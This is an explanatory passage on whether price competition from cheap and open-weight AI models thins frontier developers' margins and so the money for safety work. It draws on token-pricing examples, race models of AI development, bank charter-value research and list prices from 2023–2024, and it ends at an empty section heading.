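# Price competition from low-cost and open-weight AI models, and the money available for safety

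## How model sales could pay for safety work

Companies that train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, charge people to use them. Part of the income pays for the computers that run the models. Some of the rest can pay for safety work, which includes research into how models go wrong, testing before release, safeguards against misuse, and occasionally a decision to keep a model or feature off the market. Since 2023, the price of using a model of any given ability has fallen steeply. Over the same period, developers such as DeepSeek in China and Meta in the United States have released capable models that anyone can download and run.

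The worry is that cheap models reduce the income that pays for safety work. This applies mainly to frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google whose models are at or near the highest measured capability. The argument has several steps, any of which could be wrong.

### How developers sell access

According to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), businesses most commonly adopt AI models through an API, or application programming interface. The customer's software sends text to the model over the internet and gets text back. The paper studies this trade with usage data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to hundreds of models.

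AI developers charge for API use by the token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word page is roughly 1,000 tokens. Developers quote prices in dollars per million tokens, with separate rates for input, output and cached input.

Input is the text the customer sends. Output is the text the model generates, and it costs more because a model can process a prompt in a single pass but has to produce its answer one token after another. Many recent models also generate a long series of reasoning tokens before the answer, which customers pay for at the output rate even though the answer does not show them. Cached input is text the system has already processed and stored, such as the earlier part of a long conversation. Reusing it skips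 most of the computation, so it sells at a small fraction of the input rate.

OpenAI tells its customers that the token charge is the number of tokens of each type, in millions, multiplied by the rate for that type and added together. Anthropic's *Pricing* page gives an example for Claude Opus 5.5, which in December 2026 cost $4 per million input tokens, $20 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. An hour of coding that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens costs 58 cents, made up of 20 cents for input, 30 cents for output and 8 cents for running time. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the total falls to 42.8 cents.

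Caching matters far more for agents, models that work through long tasks in many steps, because each step processes the whole conversation again. In *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, Woolf (2026) estimates that cache reads make up 96 to 99 per cent of token expenditure in agentic coding. If that is right, a developer can cut an agent's bill deeply by lowering the price of cache reads, without changing the input and output rates that most people compare. But a lower price per token does not always mean a lower bill, as OpenAI warns its customers, because models split the same text into different numbers of tokens and produce different amounts of output and reasoning.

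The same model can also sell at several prices. Anthropic charges $20 per million output tokens for Opus 5.5 at the standard rate, $10 for slower batch jobs, and $40 for faster output. A claim that prices fell is therefore unclear unless it specifies the model and the rate.

Subscribers instead pay a flat monthly fee, and the seller limits their use rather than metering it. For example, ChatGPT's business and higher-priced personal plans include OpenAI's top model with a weekly or monthly cap on messages, according to the vendor Yotta Labs (2026). Because the seller's cost rises with use but the fee doesn't, a heavy user can cost more than the fee brings in. Price competition affects subscriptions too. Woolf notes that the API price cuts of 2026 also applied to use through subscription coding tools.

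### What an open-weight release changes

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and whoever has them can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own machines or places them with chosen partners. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone with the hardware can run the model or sell access to it. Publishing the weights is enough to affect prices, but it does not make a model open source in the strict sense, because the standard definition also asks for an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none of them came with such an account.

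Once the weights are public, the developer no longer decides who sells the model. Specialist hosts buy or rent chips, load the weights and compete for customers. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 hosts in early 2025 and 90 by the end of that year. Most of them served open models, and some models had more than 20 hosts. Li, He and colleagues, whose company runs a service that routes requests between hosts, found that 24 of the 29 hosts on its list offered at least one DeepSeek model (*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, 2026).

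None of these hosts paid to train the model, so none has to earn the training cost back. If one host charges well above its serving cost (the cost of running a trained model for users), another can undercut it, and this competition pushes the price towards serving cost. A closed model has one seller, or a few under contract, and its price can stay well above serving cost for as long as buyers see no adequate substitute.

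Competition does not push the price of open models all the way down to the cost of serving them. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, sent the same tasks to competing hosts of six open models and found prices for one model up to 8.8 times apart. The more expensive hosts were consistently faster but not reliably more accurate, so part of the price difference is a charge for speed. Li and colleagues found that list prices for many models cluster near the developer's official price, which suggests that hosts use that price as a reference point rather than simply adding up their costs. Some hosts give access away to attract customers. The price of an open model is therefore only a rough guide to what it costs to serve. *Observations about LLM inference pricing* gives the same caution, based on the wide variation between hosts.

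### Price, margin, profit and rent

Alder, a hypothetical company, sells access to one closed model. In a year it sells 100 trillion tokens at an average price of $10 per million, which brings in $1 billion. Serving those tokens costs $4 per million, or $400 million. That leaves a gross profit of $600 million and a gross margin (gross profit as a share of revenue) of 60 per cent.

Alder also spends $350 million on training its next model, $100 million on sales and administration, and $50 million on safety. That leaves an operating profit of $100 million.

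Rent is a different quantity. Economists use the word for earnings above what a firm needs to stay in business, when the firm owes them to an advantage that rivals cannot yet match. Suppose that Alder must train new models and run its offices to survive, and that its investors would take their money elsewhere for a return of less than $40 million a year. Subtract those three sums from the gross profit and $110 million remains. That is Alder's rent. It has put $50 million of it into safety and kept $60 million. Operating profit on its own understates what Alder could afford to spend on safety, because the safety budget has already come out of it. (The example treats that whole budget as optional. In a real company customers and regulators insist on some of it.)

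Now let the price halve to $5. What happens to Alder depends on two other numbers, its serving cost and its sales.

| What happens to Alder | Price per million tokens | Serving cost per million | Tokens sold | Gross margin | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | $10 | $4 | 100 trillion | 60% | $600 million |
| Serving cost halves too, sales stay flat | $5 | $2 | 100 trillion | 60% | $300 million |
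| Serving cost halves too, sales triple | $5 | $2 | 300 trillion | 60% | $900 million |
| Serving cost does not move, sales stay flat | $5 | $4 | 100 trillion | 20% | $100 million |
| Serving cost does not move, sales triple | $5 | $4 | 300 trillion | 20% | $300 million |

In these scenarios, the same price cut leaves Alder with gross profit anywhere between $100 million and $900 million, so you can't tell from the price alone whether the company is richer or poorer. Alder needs $500 million to cover training, administration and safety. If its serving cost halves and its sales stay flat, its margin is unchanged but it cannot cover those expenses. If its sales also triple, it can cover them with $400 million left over.

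### Slack, and where it comes from

A firm's capacity for safety work depends on its slack, which is the money, computing power and time it can spend without endangering its survival or competitive position. Slack can come from economic rent or from investors, so a company that loses money every year can still have plenty if its investors keep funding it. Anthropic, for example, had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, according to an estimate by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A parent company can also provide slack. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to a group that earns most of its money from advertising, and a fall in the price of tokens does not directly reduce that income.

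However, some of a developer's cash is already committed, so not all of it is slack. Frontier developers sign long contracts for computing power. Anthropic's revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. The company listed this mismatch among its risks, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that one group of contracts will cost the company about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. When sales disappoint, such bills stay the same, so slack shrinks quickly.

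Investors fund losses today because they hope for large earnings later. If they came to believe that cheap models would compete those earnings away, they would have less reason to keep investing. Price competition can therefore reduce slack even at a company that has never funded itself from its margins.

### What safety effort uses up

Safety research takes skilled staff and computing power, which could instead go toward making the next model more capable. Money eases this trade-off as long as there are researchers to hire and chips to rent.

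Testing a model before release takes weeks, and spending more money does little to replace that time. A developer can hire more testers, but each day of testing loses sales to rivals whose models are already available. Anthropic acknowledged in its IPO filing that new models could arrive too fast to leave enough time to evaluate and safeguard them (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

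Safeguards use computing power for as long as the model is on sale, which adds to the cost of every request. The usual ones are classifiers, which are smaller programs that screen requests and answers for signs of misuse, and systems that monitor accounts for suspicious patterns. Suppose screening adds 5 per cent to Alder's serving cost of $4 per million tokens, or 20 cents. At a price of $10, Alder has $6 left after serving costs, and screening takes about 3 per cent of that. At a price of $5, it has $1 left, and screening takes a fifth. Alder then has more reason to cut back on screening, even though the screening costs the same.

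A developer that withholds a model loses sales, but it can still sell the model to some customers. The price list in OpenAI's *Flagship models* includes gpt-6-cyber, a model for cybersecurity work that OpenAI sells only to customers it has approved, at twice the token rates of its general model, GPT-6 Astra. The higher rate may recover some of what OpenAI loses by turning other buyers away.

Thin margins reduce the profit a company gives up when it delays a feature. If Alder delays a feature that would have brought in $50 million in sales over six months, it gives up $30 million of gross profit at a margin of 60 per cent but only $10 million at a margin of 20 per cent. The loss is larger if the delay sends customers to a rival for good, because Alder then loses their later business as well.

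### The claim as a chain of four links

The claim that low-cost and open-weight models reduce safety work can now be put exactly:

1. Cheap rivals lower the prices that frontier developers charge.
2. Lower prices thin those developers' margins.
3. Thin margins reduce their slack.
4. Less slack reduces their safety effort.

A frontier developer can keep its prices up despite cheap rivals if its customers think the better model is worth the premium. The evidence on this is mixed. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of prices across the market, found that closed competitors made measurable price cuts after each major open release. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, found that demand responds only weakly to price and that closed developers keep their pricing power for the work that matters most to customers. Both findings can be true if developers cut prices where customers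 might leave and hold them where customers will stay. A formal model described in Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* predicts roughly this pattern.

Lower prices don't reduce margins if the cost of serving the model falls as fast as the price. When Anthropic priced Claude Opus 5.5 below the previous version, it explained that the new model "requires less compute to serve" (quoted in Woolf). That may well be true, but a company forced by competitors to cut prices would have good reason to say the same, so only cost figures can settle whether serving cost fell as fast as the price.

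Thin margins will not reduce slack if sales grow enough to make up the difference, or if investors or a parent company cover it.

A company with less spare money will not cut its safety work if it regards that work as an unavoidable cost. There are commercial reasons for this view. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that a serious safety incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. There can also be legal reasons. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose, as it explains in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That duty does not set a minimum budget for safety, however. Spare money also helps safety only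 if managers would spend it on safety work, and they could instead spend it on a larger training run.

Competition can also reduce safety work without lowering margins. A developer that expects a rival to release a model next month has a reason to cut its testing short, however much cash it holds. Shorter testing times during a price war would therefore not be enough to show that a lack of money was the cause.

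## What theorists expected before prices fell

Between 2013 and 2019, when there was hardly any market for language models, theorists of AI competition mainly explained why developers racing to be first would take fewer safety precautions. They wrote much less about developers that earn too little to pay for safety work. The argument that cheap models reduce safety work therefore also has to draw on the economics of pricing and banking.

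### Racing to be first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 40 per cent chance of success and a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success in between.

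Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, the leader is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up, and each team values its own success at 1 and a rival's at 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up could win by choosing just under 0.4. The runner-up would prefer a 40 per cent chance of its own success to a 60 per cent chance of the leader's. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.4, where the runner-up no longer gains by overtaking it. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 80 per cent.

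In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the teams' "enmity", which is how much less they value a rival's success than their own. More teams raise the risk of disaster, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. With enmity at its maximum of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. These figures follow from the assumption that a team can always gain ground by taking less care, and are not forecasts.

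An open-weight release could make this race more dangerous by helping the runner-up catch up. A free model that trails well behind the top two would have no effect, because the leader's safety depends only on its closest rival. The teams have no customers or budgets, so money plays no part, and any team could choose complete safety if it were willing to lose.

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) applied similar reasoning to developers that publish their work. If everyone has the same algorithms and source code, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can stay near the front. A leader then finds it hard to pause. Bostrom imagined a safety mechanism that takes six months to design and test after the rest of the system is complete. In a close race, a team that spent those six months on safety might lose the lead to a less careful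 one. Having more teams near the front also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

Close competition also makes it hard to adopt safety measures that reduce performance. Bostrom's example is a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a big enough lead might have the "slack" to accept such a handicap for a while. By slack he meant a technical lead rather than money, and a developer can have either without the other.

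In both works, the race has a finish line. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, allowed for a race without one in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). In such a race, companies keep competing to stay ahead, which is closer to the market that later developed. The three argued that if one company speeds up by spending less on safety, its rivals have a reason to do the same. If all of them do it, each ends up in roughly the position it would have had anyway, but with riskier products.

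Their argument depends on an advantage to being first, which they acknowledged may not exist. A company that arrives later can build on the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If followers do better than leaders, companies have less reason to hurry.

Askell and colleagues also discussed price wars, but as a contrast to safety races. Companies in a price war would all earn more if they stopped, just as companies in a safety race would all prefer safer products. Yet a price war mostly helps consumers, because they pay less. Askell and colleagues did not consider whether a price war might also use up the money that pays for safety.

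### How openness reduces profit

Bostrom came closer to that question in the part of his paper on the medium term. He argued that companies invest in research partly because they expect to profit from being the only ones with the results. A rule that forced them to share their ideas would reduce those profits and could slow research down. He did not say that it would reduce safety work, and his separate argument about pausing depends on how far ahead the leader is.

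The two arguments can support opposite conclusions. Bostrom thought that faster progress would leave less time to prepare for advanced AI. If openness reduces profits, and lower profits slow research, safety work has more time to catch up. He did not put much weight on this, since he expected modest changes in openness to have only a modest effect on speed. Still, anyone who argues that lower profits harm safety should count the slowdown as well as the smaller budgets.

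He also gave reasons why a company might keep earning money from work it shares. Copying takes time, so the first company has the market to itself for a while even when nothing stops others from using the idea. A company can also give away one product to sell another, as when a software firm releases its program for free and charges for technical support. An AI developer that owns a cloud business could do the same by releasing a model and renting out the computers to run it.

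Bostrom was writing about source code and published research, which affect competition differently from open weights. Open weights let hosts sell the same capability without having paid to train it, but they don't show how to train a better model. They therefore threaten a leader's profits more directly than its technical lead, which is more directly threatened by a published training method.

### The highest price a closed model can charge

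A simple calculation shows how much an open model can reduce a closed model's profits. Suppose many hosts offer the same open model, and competition drives its price down to their serving cost, c0. A closed model does the same job better, and the improvement is worth L to the buyer. Amounts are in dollars per million tokens, and both models use the same number of tokens for the job.

A buyer who chooses the open model pays c0. The closed model is worth an extra L, so the buyer will pay at most c0 + L for it. If serving the closed model costs its developer c, the most it can keep per million tokens is:

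margin = L + c0 − c

If L is $6, c0 is $2 and c is $3, the developer can charge at most $8 and keep $5. The table shows what happens when these numbers change.

| What changes | L | c0 | c | Highest price | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | $6 | $2 | $3 | $8 | $5 |
| The open model improves | $2 | $2 | $3 | $4 | $1 |
| Both serving costs halve | $6 | $1 | $1.50 | $7 | $5.50 |
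| Only the open model's serving cost halves | $6 | $1 | $3 | $7 | $4 |

In the last two rows, the price falls from $8 to $7, but the developer earns more per token than before in one and less in the other. A falling price therefore doesn't show that rents are falling. To find out, one also needs to know how the developer's costs and the value buyers place on its lead have changed.

In the third row, cheaper computing raises the developer's margin only because the closed model costs more to serve than the open one. When both costs halve, the developer saves $1.50, while the highest price it can charge falls by only $1. If the closed model cost $1 to serve and the open one $2, halving both costs would reduce the developer's margin from $7 to $6.50.

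The greater danger to the developer is a fall in L. With the costs in the first row, the developer cannot cover its serving cost unless L is more than $1. L includes every reason buyers have to prefer the closed model, such as its ability, technical support, reliability and the trouble of switching. It also varies between buyers, so a developer can cut some of its prices and hold others. For example, a law firm drafting contracts may gain a lot from the best model, while a shop sorting customer emails may gain almost nothing.

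The formula gives an upper limit on the price. Another closed developer with an equally good model could push the price lower, even if no open model existed. The limit is higher when hosts charge more than their serving cost, as they often do, because buyers compare the closed model's price with what they would pay for the open one.

### Why lower profits might mean more risk

Economics and management theory offer two reasons to expect a less profitable developer to take less care. It has less money to spend on care, and it has less to lose if something goes wrong.

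Management scholars call a firm's spare resources organizational slack. A firm with slack can absorb a bad year or pay for work with no immediate return, which often includes research on how models go wrong. When slack disappears, managers are likely to protect products that bring in revenue and postpone other work.

But a company that cares only about profit has no reason to spend its spare money on safety. Askell and colleagues noted that such a company would invest in responsible development only as long as the next dollar earned as much there as it would elsewhere. If the company can raise money easily, it will make the same choice whether its margin is $5 or $1, because it will borrow to fund safety work that pays for itself and won't fund the rest however much money it has.

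Slack therefore matters most when a company cannot raise outside money, or when its managers want more safety than profit alone would justify. Askell and colleagues thought many companies were in that position, because the people who run them and work for them care about the effects of their products. Managers can act on that concern only if they have money to spare. If that money comes from investors rather than profit margins, the investors may want a say in how the company spends it.

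The other reason comes from banking. A bank's licence, or charter, is valuable if the law limits how many competitors the bank has, and the bank loses that value if it fails. *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* describes the usual theory that a bank with more market power earns higher rents, so it has more to lose from bankruptcy and takes fewer risks. When competition reduces those rents, taking large risks becomes more attractive.

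Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested this idea on American banks. Deposit insurance had worked well for most of its fifty years, but serious problems appeared in the early 1980s. Keeley hypothesized that growing competition had reduced the value of bank charters, and that banks had responded by buying riskier assets and holding less capital. The 1988 working-paper version used data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Keeley measured charter value by comparing the market value of a bank's assets with their book value, according to *Sources of Bank Charter Values*.

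Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, pointed out that the government's guarantee of deposits also raises a bank's market value, so this measure mixes the value of the guarantee with what it is meant to capture. Some measures of risk have a similar problem. Bad loans reduce a bank's market value and also count as a sign of risk-taking, so market value can fall as measured risk rises even if nobody chose to take more risk. Gan reported that Keeley and one other study had found the expected link, while in two more studies the results changed with the years covered. A further study found that banks with plenty of capital did not behave as the theory predicts.

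Gan looked for a cleaner test in Texas, where oil prices collapsed in 1986 and a new tax law made property less attractive to own. By the end of 1987, Houston house prices were more than 30 per cent below their 1984 level. The state's thrifts, banks that specialise in home loans, had not caused the crash, but it wiped out their current profits. Gan found that thrifts with fewer competitors had more valuable franchises (higher expected future profits). When the crash came, thrifts with less valuable franchises were more likely to take on more risk, and the link between low franchise value and high risk grew stronger.

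This supports Keeley's account, but only for one kind of bank in one state. Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, reviewed the wider evidence and called it "mixed". They also showed that some incentives have the opposite effect, leading banks to take more risk as their markets become more concentrated. Competition can also make a bank more careful. If thin margins have brought it close to failure, it may avoid further risks that could bankrupt it.

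The banking theory is useful for AI developers because it focuses on future profits. A developer that loses money today but expects to earn a great deal later has a lot to lose from a disaster, so a price war should make it less careful only if the war reduces those expectations. Gan's results also suggest that the same fall in prices might make developers with strong prospects more cautious and lead those with weak prospects to gamble. An industry average could hide both changes.

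The comparison is weaker on who pays for failure. Deposit insurance encourages banks to take risks because the insurer covers depositors' losses. AI developers have no such scheme, but the limit on what they can pay has a similar effect. Askell and colleagues noted that a company cannot pay out more than it has, so it may give too little weight to disasters that would cost more than that. The public bears the remaining losses. Owning a valuable business would make a developer careful about accidents that could ruin it, but no more careful about those that would also kill thousands of people.

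### What a month of testing costs

Competition can also change what developers spend their money on. In the price formula, each extra dollar of L lets the developer keep an extra dollar per million tokens, which is worth $100 million a year if it sells 100 trillion tokens a year. A larger training run might add that dollar, but research into whether the model would deceive its users probably would not, unless customers noticed the result. Because open models keep improving, L shrinks unless the developer improves its own model too, so a developer whose rent depends on its lead must keep spending on capability.

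A testing delay also takes a larger share of the rent when a developer's lead is shorter. Suppose a new model would earn rent for four months, until a rival's release on a date already set. Delaying the model by one month for testing would cost a quarter of that rent, compared with a twelfth if the lead lasted a year.

A month's delay may cost the developer the same amount whether its advantage is long or short, since it gives up one month's earnings in either case. But the loss matters more when the advantage is short, because the developer has less time to recover the cost of training. Suppose the model earns $100 million a month above its serving cost and cost $300 million to train. With twelve months of advantage, the developer has $900 million left after paying for training, and a month's delay reduces that to $800 million. With four months, it has $100 million left, and a month's delay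 reduces that to zero.

This holds only if the end date is fixed. If a rival learns from the released model, for example by training its own model on the outputs, delaying the release by a month also delays the rival by a month. The developer still gets its four months of rent, only later, so it loses little. In practice some rivals work to their own schedules and others copy, so the true cost of delay probably lies in between. That cost also depends on how long open models take to match closed ones, a lag that researchers have since tried to measure.

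A very short lead could reduce the pressure to hurry. If rivals could match every new model within days, being first would earn almost nothing, and developers would have little reason to rush a release or pay for the next training run. The pressure is strongest when a lead lasts long enough to be valuable but can still be lost.

### Withholding a model when margins are thin

A developer with thin margins gives up less profit when it holds back a feature, as in Alder's case, but it also has less money to absorb the loss. Which matters more depends on how close the developer is to being unable to pay its bills.

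Suppose a developer sells 100 trillion tokens a year and a new feature would add another 10 trillion. Its staff think the feature could help people attack computer systems. Withholding the feature costs $50 million a year at a margin of $5 per million tokens and $10 million at a margin of $1. In both cases, the developer gives up one eleventh of what it could have earned.

Suppose training, salaries and other fixed costs total $105 million a year. At the higher margin, the developer earns $500 million without the feature and can easily cover them. At the lower margin, it earns $110 million with the feature and $100 million without it. Withholding the feature then gives up only a fifth as much money as at the higher margin, but is much harder to do because it turns a $5 million surplus into a $5 million loss.

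Thin margins may therefore not always discourage developers from withholding features. When margins fall, withholding may become easier for a developer with plenty of cash but harder for one that is struggling to pay for its computing contracts.

Withholding a capability also does less good if other companies will sell it anyway. This follows from Bostrom's point that when there are many competitors, at least one is likely to go ahead. Once an open model has the capability, a closed developer that holds it back loses sales but cannot stop people from getting it. The developer may still have reasons to refuse, such as its reputation or a belief that its own version would be more dangerous. Part of a wider dispute in 2026 was whether open weights have other safety benefits that make up for this.

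### Safety that customers pay for

Competition may protect safety work that makes a product more valuable. A bank, for example, will pay more for a model that doesn't leak its clients' records. Such work raises both L and cost in the price formula.

Suppose the developer whose lead has shrunk, with L at $2 and a margin of $1, can add a safeguard that costs 20 cents per million tokens and is worth 50 cents to buyers. It can then charge up to $4.50, and its serving cost rises to $3.20, so its margin grows to $1.30. Hosts of the open model may then add the same safeguard, which raises their price by 20 cents and removes the advantage it gave the developer. The developer's margin returns to $1, but it still has no reason to remove the safeguard, because that would save 20 cents and make its model worth 50 cents less to buyers.

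If the same safeguard protected only strangers, buyers would pay nothing extra for it. The developer's margin would fall to 80 cents, and a rival without the safeguard could charge less. Tests for whether a model could help someone build a weapon are largely like this, because they mostly protect people who aren't paying for the model.

Customers must also be able to tell which products are safe. Askell and colleagues compared AI systems to aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect. Customers could wait and see which systems fail, but that is a poor way to learn about irreversible failures. Even if buyers would gladly pay more for a safer product, a company can't charge more unless it can show them that its product is safer.

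Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most likely explanation was that regulation, legal liability and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. If such a rule applies to every seller, including those that host open models, the cost of complying raises c0 as well as c. The closed developer can then raise its price to recover its own compliance cost, up to the amount the rule adds to the open hosts' costs, and its thin margin is no longer a reason to skip the safety work.

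## 2023 and 2024: the first free releases and price cuts

On 1 March 2023, OpenAI began selling API access to the model behind ChatGPT, under the name GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $2 per million tokens. OpenAI said this was a tenth of the price of its existing GPT-3.5 models. Free rivals probably did not prompt the cut, because the weights of LLaMA, the Meta model that became the basis for most early open projects, leaked online two days later.

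OpenAI attributed the price cut to lower costs, claiming that it had made ChatGPT 90 per cent cheaper to run since December and was passing the saving on (The Decoder, 2023). Its gross margin could have risen or fallen, because OpenAI compared the price with that of its older models but the cost with that of ChatGPT three months earlier. If price and serving cost both fell by nine tenths from the same starting point, the margin would have stayed the same, but OpenAI would have had to sell ten times as many tokens to earn the same gross profit.

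Later that month OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-4* page still lists these rates. Microsoft charged the same through its Azure cloud, and twice as much for a version that could read longer documents. A job with 3 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens cost $8 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and $150 on GPT-4.

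### The Google memo

In April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated an internal memo arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", an advantage that would keep competitors out. Fortune (2023) named him as the author after the memo leaked. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and said that they and other researchers they had asked disagreed with it.

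Sernau's main evidence was that, in a few weeks, hobbyists and university groups had run LLaMA on a laptop, taught it to follow instructions and built chatbots from it, often for a few hundred dollars or less. Much of this relied on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to adjust a model that someone else has already trained.

Suppose one layer of a model has a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights, or about 16.8 million numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning can change all of them. LoRA keeps them fixed and trains two thin grids, one 4,096 by 8 and one 8 by 4,096, then adds their product to the original. Together the thin grids have 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as the full grid. Sernau estimated that such an update cost about $100 for the most popular model sizes, and pointed out that people could stack one update on another.

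From this he predicted that small models that developers could improve every few days would overtake giant ones that took months to train. He also expected customers to refuse to pay for a restricted model once a free one was about as good, and open alternatives to eventually surpass OpenAI unless it changed its approach. He thought Meta had gained most from the leak, because outsiders were improving a design that Meta could use in its own products.

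The evidence was too weak to support these predictions. Sernau cited Koala, a chatbot from Berkeley with a training cost of $100. In more than half of comparisons, people either preferred Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference. But they still preferred ChatGPT slightly more often, and short chats are a poor test of whether a model can do difficult work. The comparison also left out GPT-4, which was already on sale at many times ChatGPT's price. LoRA made it cheap to adapt a good model, but somebody still had to pay to train one. Sernau's best answer was that the chip company Cerebras had trained open models from scratch, so the community no longer depended on LLaMA.

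His prediction about customers did not hold for the strongest models in the next two years, as the prices below show. It was more plausible for simple tasks, where a buyer gains little from using the best model.

The memo also bears on safety, because Sernau described usage restrictions as a commercial handicap. He asked who would pay for a restricted Google product when a free, unrestricted one was just as good. He called developers' control over how people use their models "a fiction", since anyone with forbidden purposes could use a free model instead. He recommended that Google publish the weights of some small models and accept some loss of control. In the price formula, a restriction that annoys customers reduces L, the extra value they get from the closed model. A free rival can therefore give a developer a reason to loosen its restrictions even while it still has plenty of money.

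### Why Meta gave its models away

LLaMA's licence did not allow commercial use, so companies could not lawfully build a business on the leaked weights. In July 2023, Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for "research and commercial use", as Confino (2023) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*. Hosting companies could then compete to sell access to Llama 2.

Most leading developers had good reason not to follow. Fortune (2025) described the commercial risk as rivals copying an open model, adapting it or turning it into a commodity. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had already addressed this objection in 2024, when the company was on its third generation of Llama. He said Meta did not depend on selling access to models, so releasing Llama did not hurt its revenue or its ability to pay for research "like it does for closed providers".

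This fits Bostrom's example of the company that gives away one product and earns its money from another. Meta earns most of its income from advertising, and a free model that lowers the price of AI costs it little in lost sales. It may even save money if outsiders find cheaper ways to run the model. Meta still has to recover the cost of training from its other businesses, so the policy lasts only as long as its managers think the benefits are worth that cost. (In August 2026 the company again committed itself to open releases, promising the weights of its Muse Spark 1.2 model, according to Fortune (2026).)

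Zuckerberg's comparison also implies that a closed provider would be less able to fund research if it released its own model openly. The comparison doesn't cover the effect of Meta's releases on OpenAI or Anthropic, which depends on how many of their customers saw Llama as an adequate substitute.

### List prices from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Haiku

The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens. The last column is the cost of the same job as before, with 3 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens.

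| Model | Date of price | Input | Output | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | $2 | $2 | $8 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30 | $60 | $150 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2023 | $1 | $2 | $5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $10 | $30 | $60 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | $15 | $75 | $120 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | $0.25 | $1.25 | $2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $5 | $15 | $30 |
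| GPT-3.5 Turbo | July 2024 | $0.50 | $1.50 | $3 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | $0.15 | $0.60 | $1.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | November 2024 | $1 | $5 | $8 |

The cost of the job on OpenAI's main model fell from $150 with GPT-4 to $30 with GPT-4o in fourteen months. The model also improved. InfoQ (2023) described GPT-4 Turbo as more capable than GPT-4, and VentureBeat called GPT-4o the most powerful model available to the public at its release.

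Among cheaper models, OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) announcement claimed a 99 per cent fall in the cost per token since text-davinci-003, a weaker model from 2022. OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 models had cost $20 per million tokens, ten times the GPT-3.5 Turbo price. Compared with that $20, GPT‑4o mini's input price was just over 99 per cent lower and its output price 97 per cent lower. The cost of the job in the table fell from $80 to $1.05.

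GPT-4o mini's closest rivals were also closed models. Willison (2024), a software developer who tracks model prices, compared it with Claude 3 Haiku and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, until then the best cheap models. Flash cost $0.35 for input and $0.70 for output, and GPT-4o mini was cheaper than both models on both rates. Competition with Anthropic and Google is enough to explain why OpenAI would want a very cheap model, though pressure from open models may have contributed.

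By contrast, Claude 3 Opus launched at one and a half times the price of GPT-4 Turbo for input and two and a half times the price for output, even though Llama 2 had been free for eight months. Willison noted in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic* that Anthropic's own benchmark results put Claude 3 Opus consistently ahead of GPT-4. Anthropic evidently expected enough customers to pay for the better model, contrary to Sernau's prediction.

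In November 2024 Anthropic charged four times as much for its new Claude 3.5 Haiku as for Claude 3 Haiku, and justified the increase by the new model's greater intelligence, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s new Claude 3.5 Haiku AI model is 4 times more expensive*. The same job cost about an eighth as much with GPT-4o mini, which had been on sale for four months. Anthropic also said that the new Haiku outperformed Claude 3 Opus. If so, customers who had needed Opus could now get a better model for a fifteenth of the price.

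### Cheaper ways to serve a model

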